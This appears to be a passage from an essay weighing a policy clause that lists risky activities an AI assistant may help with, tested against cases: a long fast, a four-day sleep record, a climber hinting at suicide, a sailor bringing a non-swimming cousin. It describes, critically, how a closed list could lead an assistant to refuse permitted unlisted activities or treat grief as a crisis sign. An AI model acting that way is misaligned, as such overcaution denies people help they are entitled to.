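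The result depends almost entirely on the man's answers to the assistant's questions, and a careful model would ask those questions without a list. The entry only prevents the assistant from refusing on the grounds that fasting is foolish. A drafter could add a limit, such as three days, which would be as easy to check as Colorado's 100-foot rule for hydrants. But no single limit suits everyone, and a man who had read the rule could leave the length of his fast out of the request.

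A student wants to stay awake for four days to beat his own record, an activity the list doesn't mention. Under the clause, the assistant should infer nothing from the omission, so it has to apply the definition. Staying awake is lawful, and the danger falls mainly on him as long as he doesn't drive. The assistant could also compare it with the listed activities, as the Michigan court did with the timing shack, but it would have the same difficulty deciding what they have in common. Staying awake belongs with them if their common feature is that they test the body, but not if it is that they are established pastimes with well-known precautions.

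The student may also be fit to choose now and unfit by the third night, so the assistant has to reconsider if he asks for more advice. An assistant judging case by case would consider all these points in fewer steps. An assistant following a closed list might refuse him, and the next student too, until somebody amended the document.

Another man asks about the same gully as the woman. He adds that he has found a new home for his dog and that it doesn't much matter whether he gets down. The exception for someone who wants to come to harm applies, so the assistant should stop planning the climb, ask him directly whether he is thinking about suicide, and urge him to contact a crisis line or someone who can be with him.

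A good model would do this without the clause. With the list, a model that recognises a listed activity may start discussing equipment and give too little weight to the remark about the dog, so it should check the exceptions first. But a widow who mentions that she took up climbing after her husband died is not necessarily in crisis, and a model that treats her grief as a warning sign takes away the freedom the list was supposed to protect. Published examples of cases that do and don't fall under the exception would probably help more than extra wording in it.

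Finally, a man wants to sail round a headland in a strong wind, a risk the list covers. Then he mentions that his cousin, who can't swim and has never been on a boat, is coming as a passenger. He can accept the danger for himself but not for her, so the exception allows the assistant to refuse. It should decline to plan that trip with the cousin on board, but it should still suggest a calmer day and tell him about lifejackets in case he goes anyway.

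Suppose the sailor replies that his companion knows the risks and is keen to come. The clause allows for people who have knowingly agreed, because otherwise the exception would cover every pair of climbers on a rope. But the assistant has only his word that she agreed. A lie about her consent puts her in danger, whereas a lie about his own experience is most likely to hurt him. The assistant could reasonably ask what she has been told, and give his assurance little weight if she has never sailed. A model would have to consider the same facts without the clause, but the clause at least gives it a settled rule to start from, which is that the sailor's own willingness isn't enough.
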